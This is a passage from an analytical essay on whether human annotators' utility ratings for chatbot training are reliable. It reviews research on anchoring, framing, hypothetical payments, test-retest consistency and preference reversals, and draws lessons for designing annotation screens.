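In psychology, an "anchor" is a number that pulls later answers towards itself, whereas the anchors of a utility scale are its best and worst outcomes. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, then stated the most they would pay. Each answer had some chance of leading to a real purchase.

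The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $55.64 for the keyboard and $26.18 for the trackball. The fifth with the lowest numbers offered $16.09 and $8.64. Nearly everyone valued the keyboard more than the trackball, so rankings would not have revealed a problem. But the gap between the average offers for the two products was $29.46 in the first group and $7.45 in the second.

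Ariely and his co-authors think that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. In their example, a student would pay between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Asked whether she would pay $25 for the average bottle, she could answer either way, and says yes. From then on she values both bottles above $25 and the rare one above the average one. Her later answers look orderly because they agree with her first, which was partly arbitrary.

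They found the same pattern with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. People who first considered being paid 50 cents to hear it again later asked for an average of 60 cents per noise, while those who first considered 10 cents asked for 40. All of them had already heard the noise, and the effect did not fade as they heard more of it.

For training a model, it matters whether a stray number moves all of an annotator's values by the same factor. Both groups in Ariely's data valued the keyboard at about twice as much as the trackball, even though the dollar gap was four times as large in one group. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation, which would remove a common factor like this. It would not help if each prompt came with its own stray number. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*,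 gave the same person different numbers for different products, and the numbers still moved the prices.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the original experiment. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports a laboratory version with 78 students and computer-generated random numbers. The students with the highest numbers offered between 0.7 and 1.4 times as much as those with the lowest, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In Ariely's class, they offered two to three and a half times as much. The 2012 study also found no effect on the prices people set for lotteries, but it cites earlier experiments that did find one, so this result offers little reassurance about the standard gamble.

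Yoon and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement in an experiment with 392 students. They varied the source of the number and whether the experiment took place in a class or a laboratory. Neither factor explained the disagreement, and the effects were strong throughout, about midway between the earlier results. It did matter whether the stray numbers fell within the range of prices that people found plausible. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on all kinds of judgement, puts the average difference between high and low anchors at about 0.8 standard deviations. It also found smaller effects, or none, when the number was random or people had an incentive to answer well.

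Anchoring on prices seems real but uneven. Annotation screens rarely show identity numbers, but they often show numbers that look relevant, such as a sample payment in the instructions, a slider's starting position or another annotator's score. These probably bias answers more, since Yoon's team cite experiments in which relevant numbers had a stronger effect than irrelevant ones. Developers can't solve the problem by hiring people who resist anchoring, because existing measures do not reliably identify them, as Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) found after examining more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*.

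### Quantities

If a person values each bird's life, saving 200,000 birds should be worth much more to them than saving 2,000. In a 1993 survey, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Economists call this insensitivity to scope. A 1997 review by Richard Carson found that most surveys that tested for it detected some response to quantity, but such a response can still be far less than proportional.

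One explanation is that a quantity means little without something to compare it with. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment with two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. When each person rated only one candidate, the first got better ratings, presumably because people could not tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. People who saw both candidates preferred the second.

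An annotator usually sees one prompt at a time. Someone who reads advice with a 1% risk of serious injury, and an hour later advice with a 10% risk, may give both about the same utility. Showing the two side by side should make the difference easier to notice, though the annotator's sense of how much worse the second is may still depend on their first answer.

### Hypothetical payments

Because Whitfill and Slocum's labelers did not have to pay, they could ignore their budget and overstate what they would pay. Estimates of how much people overstate hypothetical payments vary considerably. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy and colleagues, 2005) reports a median ratio of stated to actual payments of 1.35 across 83 cases, with a few very high ratios. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pools 77 studies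 and reports that people overstated by 21% on average. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons, reports an average ratio of 3.2.

Extreme cases probably account for some of the disagreement, because they raise an average much more than a median. Schmidt and Bijmolt also covered only private goods, which people buy for themselves, whereas Murphy's team included public goods such as environmental protection. Paying for a stranger to get better advice, as an annotator does, falls between the two, so 21% may be too optimistic.

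If the doctor in the chest-pain case exaggerates both payments by 21%, the $5 to avoid a needless trip and the $70 to avoid a heart attack at home, their ratio and the threshold stay the same. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people exaggerate more for expensive products. If the doctor overstated the $5 by 10% and the $70 by 40%, the real payments would be about $4.55 and $50. The ratio would then fall from 14 to 11, and the threshold would rise from 6.7% to 8.3%.

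Real payments are not necessarily the better measure of utility. A limited budget may hold down what people actually pay for expensive items, which would explain some of the apparent exaggeration in the amounts they state. For a developer who wants to know how much worse a heart attack is than a wasted afternoon, the stated amounts could be closer to the truth.

Schmidt and Bijmolt also found that prices inferred from people's choices among products were about 10 percentage points further from real payments than prices people stated directly. This supports Whitfill and Slocum's decision to let labelers type an amount, though many marketing researchers distrust direct questions about price and prefer to infer it.

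### Other items on the screen

Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions on the same page. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Added together, those choices gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices would have given a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. Only 3% chose them, although people always pick the better combination when they are shown the totals.

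The participants had evidently treated each decision on its own, even though they could see both. Annotators similarly judge each prompt on its own. Each judgement may seem sensible while the whole set favours a model that the annotator would reject after seeing its overall record. A developer could check for this by asking annotators to compare summaries of two models, such as one that gives 50 people slightly clearer definitions and one that gives a single person much safer medical advice.

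The order of the items may also matter. Ariely's team argue that a first answer becomes a precedent for later ones. If so, an annotator who starts with a spelling mistake may use the scale differently from one who starts with a fatal drug dose. The first annotator might give the spelling mistake 5 out of 10 and then be unable to show how much worse the overdose is. This is a plausible extension of the pricing experiments, which did not test it on chatbot answers.

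### Whether expertise protects

Tversky and Kahneman report that the framing effect in the lung cancer question was no smaller for experienced physicians, or for business students with statistical training, than for patients. The participants included 424 physicians, so a developer who hires doctors to judge medical answers may not avoid these problems.

Macchi and Zulato's first experiment included 50 medical students, 50 statistics students and 50 students from other departments. The original wording produced a large effect in every group. The effect was strongest among the statistics students, but the groups are too small to support strong conclusions about the differences between them.

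Doctors' sensitivity to wording also seems to depend on whom they are treating. In one scenario in the dissertation *Human decision-making in medicine*, the wording changed which treatment physicians chose for patients with haemophilia but not for intravenous drug users. Expertise probably does not explain the lack of effect for drug users, since the same physicians judged both groups.

McNeil's physicians had to imagine being ill themselves rather than advise a patient. They might do better in their normal role, with time to check the figures. But annotation, like the task in that study, is unfamiliar, and it is usually done quickly. Experts are still worth hiring for what they know about the likely consequences of advice, though there is little reason to expect their utilities to be less sensitive to wording than non-experts'.

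### When a change of wording carries information

Some researchers dispute that answering the two versions differently is a mistake. Gigerenzer (2014) argues that a doctor's choice of words can signal a recommendation. A doctor who talks about survival after surgery may be hinting that surgery is a good idea, and a patient who picks up the hint is being sensible. Yeo argues in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* that if people hear "90 survive" as "at least 90 survive" and "10 die" as "at least 10 die", the two versions describe different risks, because the first allows for more survivors than the second.

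Even an arbitrary price can seem like a hint about what something is worth. Yoon and colleagues cite two experiments in which 34% and 15% of participants thought their Social Security number was informative about the value of a lottery ticket. That belief is mistaken, but it is reasonable for people who hold it to use the number.

These objections weaken the claim that framing effects prove people irrational, but they don't make the utilities reliable. If an annotator reads a hint into the question, the reply reflects the hint as well as the outcome, and a model trained on the reply cannot separate the two. The objections do support rewriting misleading questions instead of training annotators to ignore the wording, which would teach them to ignore normal English.

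By Tversky and Kahneman's standard, two versions of a question should get the same answer if the person answering would agree, on reflection, that they describe the same problem. To tell the cases apart, a developer could show a sample of annotators both versions afterwards and ask whether they describe the same problem. Annotators who say yes will probably want to correct one of their answers, and those who say no can explain what difference they saw.

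### Designing the screen

The best-tested improvement is to state quantities so that readers don't have to work out what each one includes. In Macchi and Zulato's third experiment, 430 people read only mortality figures. Among those who saw running totals, 52% thought the numbers were wrong and 17% chose surgery. Among those who saw a separate figure for each period, about 11% thought the numbers were wrong and 59% to 69% chose surgery, depending on the exact format. A gamble over chatbot answers should likewise give counts that add up to the total, such as 80 of 100 users getting the best answer and the other 20 getting the worst.

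That wording also shows both frames at once, as Gigerenzer recommends for doctors, which removes the need to pick one. In studies of medical choices, people who see survival and mortality together tend to answer much as they would after seeing mortality alone, so the result is not necessarily halfway between the two frames. Showing both makes the wording fairer and more consistent across annotators, but it does not prove that the resulting utility is the right one.

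Keeping the best and worst outcomes on the utility scale on screen, always in the same words, should help annotators judge quantities by giving them fixed points to compare each new answer with. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes utilities for chatbot answers more stable. The pricing experiments give stronger support for removing stray numbers, so a slider should have no starting position and the instructions should contain no sample payment. The response format may matter too. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports that anchoring disappeared in two experiments where people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. The researchers had changed the format only to get faster answers, so its effect on anchoring needs a direct test.

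Developers probably don't need to worry that asking questions on a computer will change the answers. *Eliciting Preferences for Alternative Cancer Drug Treatments* (O'Connor, Boyd and colleagues, 1985) found no significant difference between answers given on a computer and on paper when 208 visitors to a cancer institute and 216 nursing students were asked about drug treatments.

Randomising the order of items spreads the influence of early items across the whole set, so much of it averages out if several annotators judge each item. It does not make any single judgement more accurate, and with only one annotator per item there is nothing to average. Randomising also lets a developer measure how much order matters. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that AI annotators changed their harm ratings when a prompt was reworded, and it recommends randomising order as one of several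 routine checks on preference data.

Practice items, like those in the new UK health study, probably help people understand the task. But in Ariely's noise experiment, experience did not remove the influence of the first number, and a practice item could set the precedent for every later reply. It seems sensible, though this is also a guess, to give every annotator the same practice items and to include both trivial and disastrous answers, so that they have seen the whole range before their replies count.

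Whether to include a "no preference" button is harder to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. This shows that many people will answer a question they have no view on if the form requires it, but it doesn't show that the answers people still give when they can opt out are good measures of utility. The screen should also separate "these are equally good" from "I can't tell". A reward model can learn from "equally good", because it means the gap between the two answers being compared is zero. An annotator who can't tell has given no estimate of the gap, and recording it as zero would teach the model that the choice doesn't matter.

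## Testing whether an annotator gives the same answer twice

An annotator with no view on a question can still enter a number, and a developer can't tell it from a considered one just by looking. The simplest check is to ask the same question again later. If the same person gives the same outcome 0.40 this week and 0.85 next week, and nothing relevant has changed, the developer shouldn't treat either figure as exact.

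### Running a repeat test

In a repeat test, annotators judge some items a second time without warning. The wording, scale and anchors have to stay the same, or the test will also measure the effects of framing. If the repeat comes after ten minutes, people may remember their first answer and copy it, but after six months they may have changed their minds for good reasons. Health researchers usually wait between a few days and a month.

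Ghafouri and colleagues, who examined whether RLHF ratings reflect real preferences, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, in a different session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents a rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings, or $250 on a budget of $5,000. They also advise repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator, so checking costs proportionally more on smaller jobs. Someone who rates only 200 items would repeat up to 10% of them.

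### Reading the statistics

For utilities, the usual summary of a repeat test is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items, not from a person's changing answers to the same item:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

Suppose an annotator's utilities for different outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.20, and repeated answers about one outcome have a standard deviation of 0.10. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.80. *Validation and Preference-Based Scoring of the York Binaural Hearing-Related Quality of Life*, which tests a hearing questionnaire for young people, classes an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent.

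These bands can mislead because the ICC depends on which items are in the test. If the outcomes are all fairly similar, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same annotator with the same unsteadiness has an ICC of only 0.20. A developer could raise the ICC again by adding a few disasters to the list, without making the annotator any more consistent.

The chest-pain case shows that a high ICC doesn't rule out large changes in the decision threshold. When the doctor's utility for a needless hospital trip fell from 0.95 to 0.90 between Monday and Thursday, the threshold for sending someone to hospital nearly doubled. If the doctor repeated the other three utilities exactly, the ICC would still be 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. Developers therefore also need to know how much answers typically change, in utility units, for the outcomes that determine what the model will recommend.

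Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between first and second answers with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Suppose an annotator rates five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the first pass, and 2, 2, 4, 4 and 5 on the second. The squared difference between the two passes averages 0.4. The squared difference between two ratings drawn at random from all ten averages 3.9, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/3.9, or 0.90. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives about 0.

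Squared differences suit ratings with equal steps, but researchers can use other measures of disagreement for rankings or labels, so they can calculate alpha for comparisons too. If an annotator chooses between two answers and picks each half the time, they would disagree with themselves on 50% of repeats by chance alone. An alpha of 0.5 then means that they change their choice on 25% of repeats.

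Averaging several replies from the same person helps if the errors are independent. With a reliability of r for one reply, the average of k replies has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Two replies raise a reliability of 0.67 to 0.80, but a reliability of 0.40 needs six to reach 0.80. Few annotators would tolerate being asked the same question six times, and those who did would start to remember their answers.

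### Repeat results in health research

Health researchers have run many repeat tests, but they use different statistics, intervals and groups of people, so the methods are hard to rank. Simple ratings do fairly well. In *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, people valued pregnancy outcomes twice, 3 to 16 days apart. Agreement was substantial for the rating scale and varied little between groups. Agreement for the time trade-off was moderate overall and varied a lot, with patients more consistent than average. This favours rating scales, but a person can mark the same point on a line twice without it reflecting what they would give up for a better outcome.

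In *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques*, Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues (2018) asked participants in Indonesia to value ten health states by composite time trade-off and make seven choices between pairs of states, then repeated the interview two weeks later. The time trade-off values were stable, but the choices, which look easier to make, implied a different balance between the areas of health the second time. Seven choices per person is little data for estimating that balance, so some of the shift may come from the estimation rather than from people changing their minds.

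The only standard gamble study here is very small. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, Kharroubi, Beyh and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 adults in Lebanon a second time and got an ICC of 0.67. The average utility changed by less than 0.01, but six of the 21 changed their minds about whether the worst possible state or another severe one should rank last.

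Repeat tests of willingness to pay show the difference between ordinal and cardinal answers most clearly. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 48 people answered twice. All but one gave the same answer about whether they wanted to be tested. Of the 43 who chose a payment band both times, 25 chose the same one, and of the 42 who named an exact amount both times, 14 repeated it. This comparison exaggerates the difference a little. Nearly everyone wanted testing, so the yes-or-no answers would have matched fairly often by chance, and a change from £100 to £95 counts as a different amount. Even so, over 40% of those who chose a band both times changed bands.

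*Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation* (2025) found a similar gap within a single method. Individual choices between pairs had a kappa of 0.64, where kappa, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Each person's anchoring factor, which ties their scores to the utility scale, had an ICC of 0.12. This is a problem for a developer who plans to have one annotator value the anchors carefully and then use those values to scale thousands of quicker ratings. That plan depends most on the anchors, which individuals in this study were least able to repeat.

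The same study produced similar average values both times. Random errors partly cancel across a large group, so a health service that needs one set of values for a whole country can tolerate a lot of individual inconsistency. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, the plan for a study of how people value health gains for children, therefore argues that decision makers should care more about whether a second study would reach the same overall result than about whether each respondent is consistent. But chatbot datasets usually hold only one person's judgement of each item, so there is no group average to use instead.

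### Rating a plainly worse outcome higher

Some checks don't require asking anything twice. If one outcome is worse than another in some way and better in none, anyone who gives it a higher utility has made a mistake. In the EQ-5D, for example, severe pain with no other problems is worse than slight pain with no other problems. A developer could make a similar pair for a chatbot by taking a good answer about a medicine and changing only the dose, to a dangerous one. The check should allow small reversals, since 0.71 and 0.70 are practically tied.

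In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, Crump, Lau and colleagues (2018) asked American adolescents to value four health states, ranging from perfect to worst, in an online survey using a rating scale, time trade-off and standard gamble. Depending on the method and state, only 9% to 50% of the rankings matched the expected order. When 103 of the adolescents took the survey again a week later, the rank agreement was between 0.20 and 0.40, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Most had called the tasks very easy, including 82% for the rating scale, so how easy annotators find a task is weak evidence of how well they did it. The participants were young, unsupervised and paid a dollar, so adult annotators may do much better.

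Payments allow another check because they should add up. If an annotator would pay $3 to get answer B instead of C, and $4 to get A instead of B, they should pay about $7 to get A instead of C. An annotator who would pay only $4 to get A instead of C has ranked the answers consistently, but their numbers can't all be differences between utilities. This check is stricter than checking the order, so it is more useful to a developer who wants cardinal feedback.

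### The review of England's health values

In England, a dispute over data quality delayed the use of a set of utilities. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2017) presented values for all 3,125 health states in the EQ-5D-5L, a version of the EQ-5D health questionnaire with five levels of severity. The researchers estimated the values from the answers of 996 people, who each completed ten time trade-offs and seven choices. They argued that the data were valid because more severe states had lower values. Switching to the new version was likely to change the results of economic evaluations considerably, so the values went through an independent review before the health service could rely on them.

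Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020) reviewed the study in *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* and objected that its design made it impossible to examine inconsistent responses. They also criticised the statistical model because it was unidentified, meaning that different sets of values could fit the data equally well, and because its estimates had not converged. They recommended considering a new round of data collection.

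In *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (van Hout, Mulhern and Feng, 2020), the value set's researchers answered the review point by point in the same issue of the journal, and called many of the criticisms misleading, mistaken or irrelevant. Fiebig (2019), an outside expert, had already assessed the dispute in *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L*. Fiebig thought the review very thorough but noted that some of its complaints applied to this kind of research in general, and expected the answer to lie in "some sensible middle ground".

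OHE, a health economics research organisation, reported that NICE did not recommend the English values and told companies to convert their data to the older three-level version of the questionnaire. The values for that version came from the public in the 1990s. The new UK values that NICE adopted in August 2026 have now replaced both the English values and the 1990s ones.

Developers have to include the repeated items and the plainly worse ones from the start, because they can't add a consistency check after annotation has ended. Keeping the first answers is also useful. The new UK study left out the values that participants wanted to reconsider, which probably removed real mistakes but also makes the remaining answers look more consistent than the first answers were.

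### Ratings and comparisons of translations

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) is an early test of the same question in machine learning, using translations. The study followed the failure of a system for translating product titles to learn from 148,000 star ratings by an online shop's users. The suspected cause was that the ratings were too unreliable.

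The researchers showed German sentences from TED talks, with English machine translations, to students fluent in both languages. Sixteen students rated 800 translations from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen students saw the translations in 400 pairs and either picked the better one in each pair or said they had no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice, in different blocks.

Students agreed with themselves slightly more when comparing than when rating (average alpha 0.51 against 0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Individual students varied widely in both tasks, and with only 30 people the study could easily have missed a real advantage for comparisons. However, the researchers had picked pairs that differed a lot in quality according to an automatic score, which should have made the comparisons easier than usual.

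They then standardised the ratings by subtracting each student's average and dividing by that student's standard deviation, and trained reward models on both kinds of feedback. Standardising removes the effect of harsh and generous markers but leaves each person's agreement with themselves unchanged. They tested the reward models by checking whether translations with higher scores needed fewer edits to match a human translation. The correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on standardised ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons, where a more negative figure is better. Training a translation system with the ratings model raised its score on a standard measure of overlap with human translations from 27.0 to 28.1, while the comparisons model raised it to 27.8.

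So the less consistent feedback trained the better model. Reliability probably wasn't the reason, because ratings also did better when the researchers replaced the students with a program that scored translations with perfect consistency. A rating gives the model a number for every translation, while a comparison gives it one choice for each pair. Discarding the eight least self-consistent raters barely helped, moving the correlation from −0.22 to −0.23 and leaving the translation score at 28.1.

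In a later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, two of the same researchers and a colleague go further and call it false that translations are easier to compare than to rate (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020). But the figures they cite measure agreement between different people after some filtering. The 2018 students found comparisons slightly easier and were, if anything, more consistent at them. The experiment is best read as evidence that ratings need not be much less reliable than comparisons. Its whole training set was 800 translations, and translation models were far weaker at the time.

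### Repeated and reworded prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two newer datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators score how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. Most RLHF datasets contain too few repeated items to check consistency, but in these two the same annotator had often scored several similar prompts. They used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings, with a minimum similarity of 0.90 out of 1 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the annotator's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the differences in each dataset.

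| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same annotator | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |

These rates overstate how often annotators contradict themselves. The PRISM search matched only prompts, and just 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator was scoring two different replies, and one may have been better. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold on a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs and reports that 54.9% of them are inconsistent, though this rate probably has the same problem. The large gap between 19.9% and 54.9% is another reason not to rely on either figure.

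The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt is more harmful than the other. An annotator who scores the more harmful prompt 20 points higher is right, but the table counts the two scores as inconsistent. By the paper's more detailed classification, about 106 of the 240 observations counted as inconsistent are correct answers of this kind.

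The three pairs that ask for the same thing in different words are better evidence. Across 281 observations, the two answers were within 15 points of each other in 70.8%, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. The share more than 30 points apart was 5% for two harmless questions about executives' education, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for two requests to tamper with a nuclear reactor's controls, which one annotator rated 100 and 0.

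The two software questions averaged 48 and 49, so answers that went up roughly cancelled out those that went down. The reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, either because one wording sounded more alarming or because annotators thought the requests differed. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some annotators may see a difference between "ignoring alarms" and suppressing an automatic shutdown.

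In each of the four unequal pairs, one prompt is more harmful than the other, so a consistent annotator should score it at least as high. In 7.9% of observations, the annotator scored it more than 15 points lower. One annotator gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

A 15-point limit may suit harm ratings, but it is far too loose for some utilities. If the doctor in the chest-pain case lowered the value of a needless hospital trip by 14 points, from 0.95 to 0.81, the two answers would count as consistent, even though the threshold would rise from 6.7% to 21%. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest setting the limit, where possible, at the smallest change that would alter the training signal. For utilities, this means setting a different limit for each outcome.

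### Forty-four contradictions

To find out why people contradict themselves, the researchers narrowed the PRISM cases to those where the prompt, reply and chatbot were all identical. This left 44 cases, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, where the annotator has no real preference and answers only because the task requires it. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They classed four of the rest as mistakes in doing the task and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

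One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which the researchers count as a non-attitude. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They call this a constructed preference because the reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. In a case of inattention or confusion, an annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a chatbot reply that only repeated the user's message.

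The 44 cases are too few to establish that 57% of inconsistent ratings are non-attitudes, and because they were all selected for being inconsistent, they can't show the share among all ratings. The researchers also assigned the causes by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have been sure each time that it was fine but not known what number "fine" should get. If so, clear anchors would fix the problem. For such content, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether the reply is acceptable.

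### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

They claim that removing the least consistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Here they measured inconsistency differently. They sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each annotator's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores varied about as much within a theme as in a random set.

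Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and a person's ratio and average harm score correlated at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive as well as noisy, so averaging everyone's answers makes dangerous prompts look safer.

But this ratio compares scores for different prompts on the same theme, not repeated answers to the same prompt. Two prompts about self-harm can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so an annotator who gives one 20 and the other 90 may be distinguishing carefully between them. An annotator who scores every prompt on the theme near 100 would look more consistent. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from how the researchers defined consistency.

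The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the underlying simulation, five annotators at a time voted on each prompt, with scores above 50 counting as harmful. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 of them would be 11%, and the published 18.6% is close to the two counts combined. The second count also suggests that many verdicts are close enough to change when the voters change, whichever half is voting.

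The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also report that most annotators' scores varied less within a theme than at random, which suggests the answers have some real structure. Age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, and the ratio varied more between themes than between people, so developers are unlikely to fix the inconsistency by recruiting different kinds of people.

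### Inattention, noise or no preference

An annotator who scores the same reply 87 the first time and 54 the second may not have been paying attention, may have a stable preference but report it imprecisely, or may have had no preference until asked. Developers can replace inattentive annotators and average repeated scores to reduce noise, but collecting more scores won't reveal a preference if the annotator doesn't have one.

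In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described two extreme views of what happens when researchers ask people for their values. On one view, people already have an answer to almost any question, and researchers only have to ask it properly. On the other, people have settled values about a few basic or familiar matters and must work out the rest when asked. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences in this way. The political scientist Philip Converse had reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related, and he concluded that many of them had no attitude to report.

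Defenders of current practice can answer that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for inconsistent choices, and that developers can extend it with a separate noise level for each annotator or item. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that this is often the right approach to constructed preferences. If someone prefers answer A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and training on it can be reasonable. But they object that a noise model doesn't distinguish answers that carry no information from answers that are informative as long as the wording stays the same. They add that errors which lean towards permissiveness will not cancel out. The first objection is stronger, since the evidence for the lean depends on the doubtful ratio. The PluriHarms evidence partly supports each side, because the differences within pairs looked like noise for the software questions but not for the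 reactor requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the concern about inattention by noting that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently. The strength of this evidence depends on the checks. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with paid online annotators that standard attention checks revealed less about annotators' behaviour than golden questions did. A golden question has an almost certain answer but looks like the rest of the task, so annotators can't spot it and make a special effort.

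One of the models that Liu and colleagues describe suggests a way to separate the explanations. An annotator pays attention to a share θ of the questions and guesses on the others. On a comparison with an obvious answer, this person gives the same reply twice with probability

(1 + θ²)/2

An annotator who pays attention 80% of the time and guesses at random otherwise will get an obvious comparison wrong 10% of the time and give the same answer twice 82% of the time. On a comparison where an attentive person would be evenly torn, the chance of giving the same answer twice is 50%, however often the annotator pays attention. Inconsistent answers to easy questions therefore indicate carelessness, because a lack of preference causes inconsistency only on hard ones.

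A developer should repeat both the easy and the hard questions. If an annotator fails the easy ones, their answers to the hard ones are not evidence of their preferences. If only the answers to the hard ones vary, asking those a few more times with different wording will help show why. Answers that scatter around the same value under every wording look like ordinary noise, while answers that change with the wording look constructed. Averaging many constructed answers to one version of a question would only reproduce that version's influence. If a person's repeated answers are no closer together than their answers to unrelated questions, the developer has learned nothing about the outcome and should leave it out. These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that an extremely unstable constructed preference and a non-attitude can produce identical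 answers.

An annotator can give the same answer twice and still be wrong. One who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the developer meant "useful to someone in distress". Repeat tests will also miss an annotator who settled on an arbitrary number for the first item and has stuck to it since, like the students who priced keyboards after writing down their Social Security digits.

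## Testing whether different questions give the same utility

An annotator can answer each of two questions consistently and still contradict themselves between the two. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked students to choose between bets and then to price each one. One student chose three times between a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and a bet with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600, and he picked the safer bet every time. According to the interview transcript, he also priced each bet three times, putting the safer one at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. His choices and his prices would both pass a repeat test, but they rank the two bets in opposite orders.

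His answers violate procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking give the same preference. Only the kind of answer changed here, whereas in a framing effect the description of the options changes. If procedure invariance fails, part of any measured utility comes from the method of asking, and repeating the same question won't remove that part.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

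In the first of Lichtenstein and Slovic's three experiments, 173 students chose between pairs of imaginary bets. One pair offered:

- a likely bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets have almost the same average payoff, $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose the likely bet about half the time. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In 83% of the cases where they had chosen the likely bet, they put a higher price on the long shot, which is called a preference reversal. They rarely did the opposite, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the likely bet.

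| Experiment | Students | Price | Chose the likely bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the likely bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
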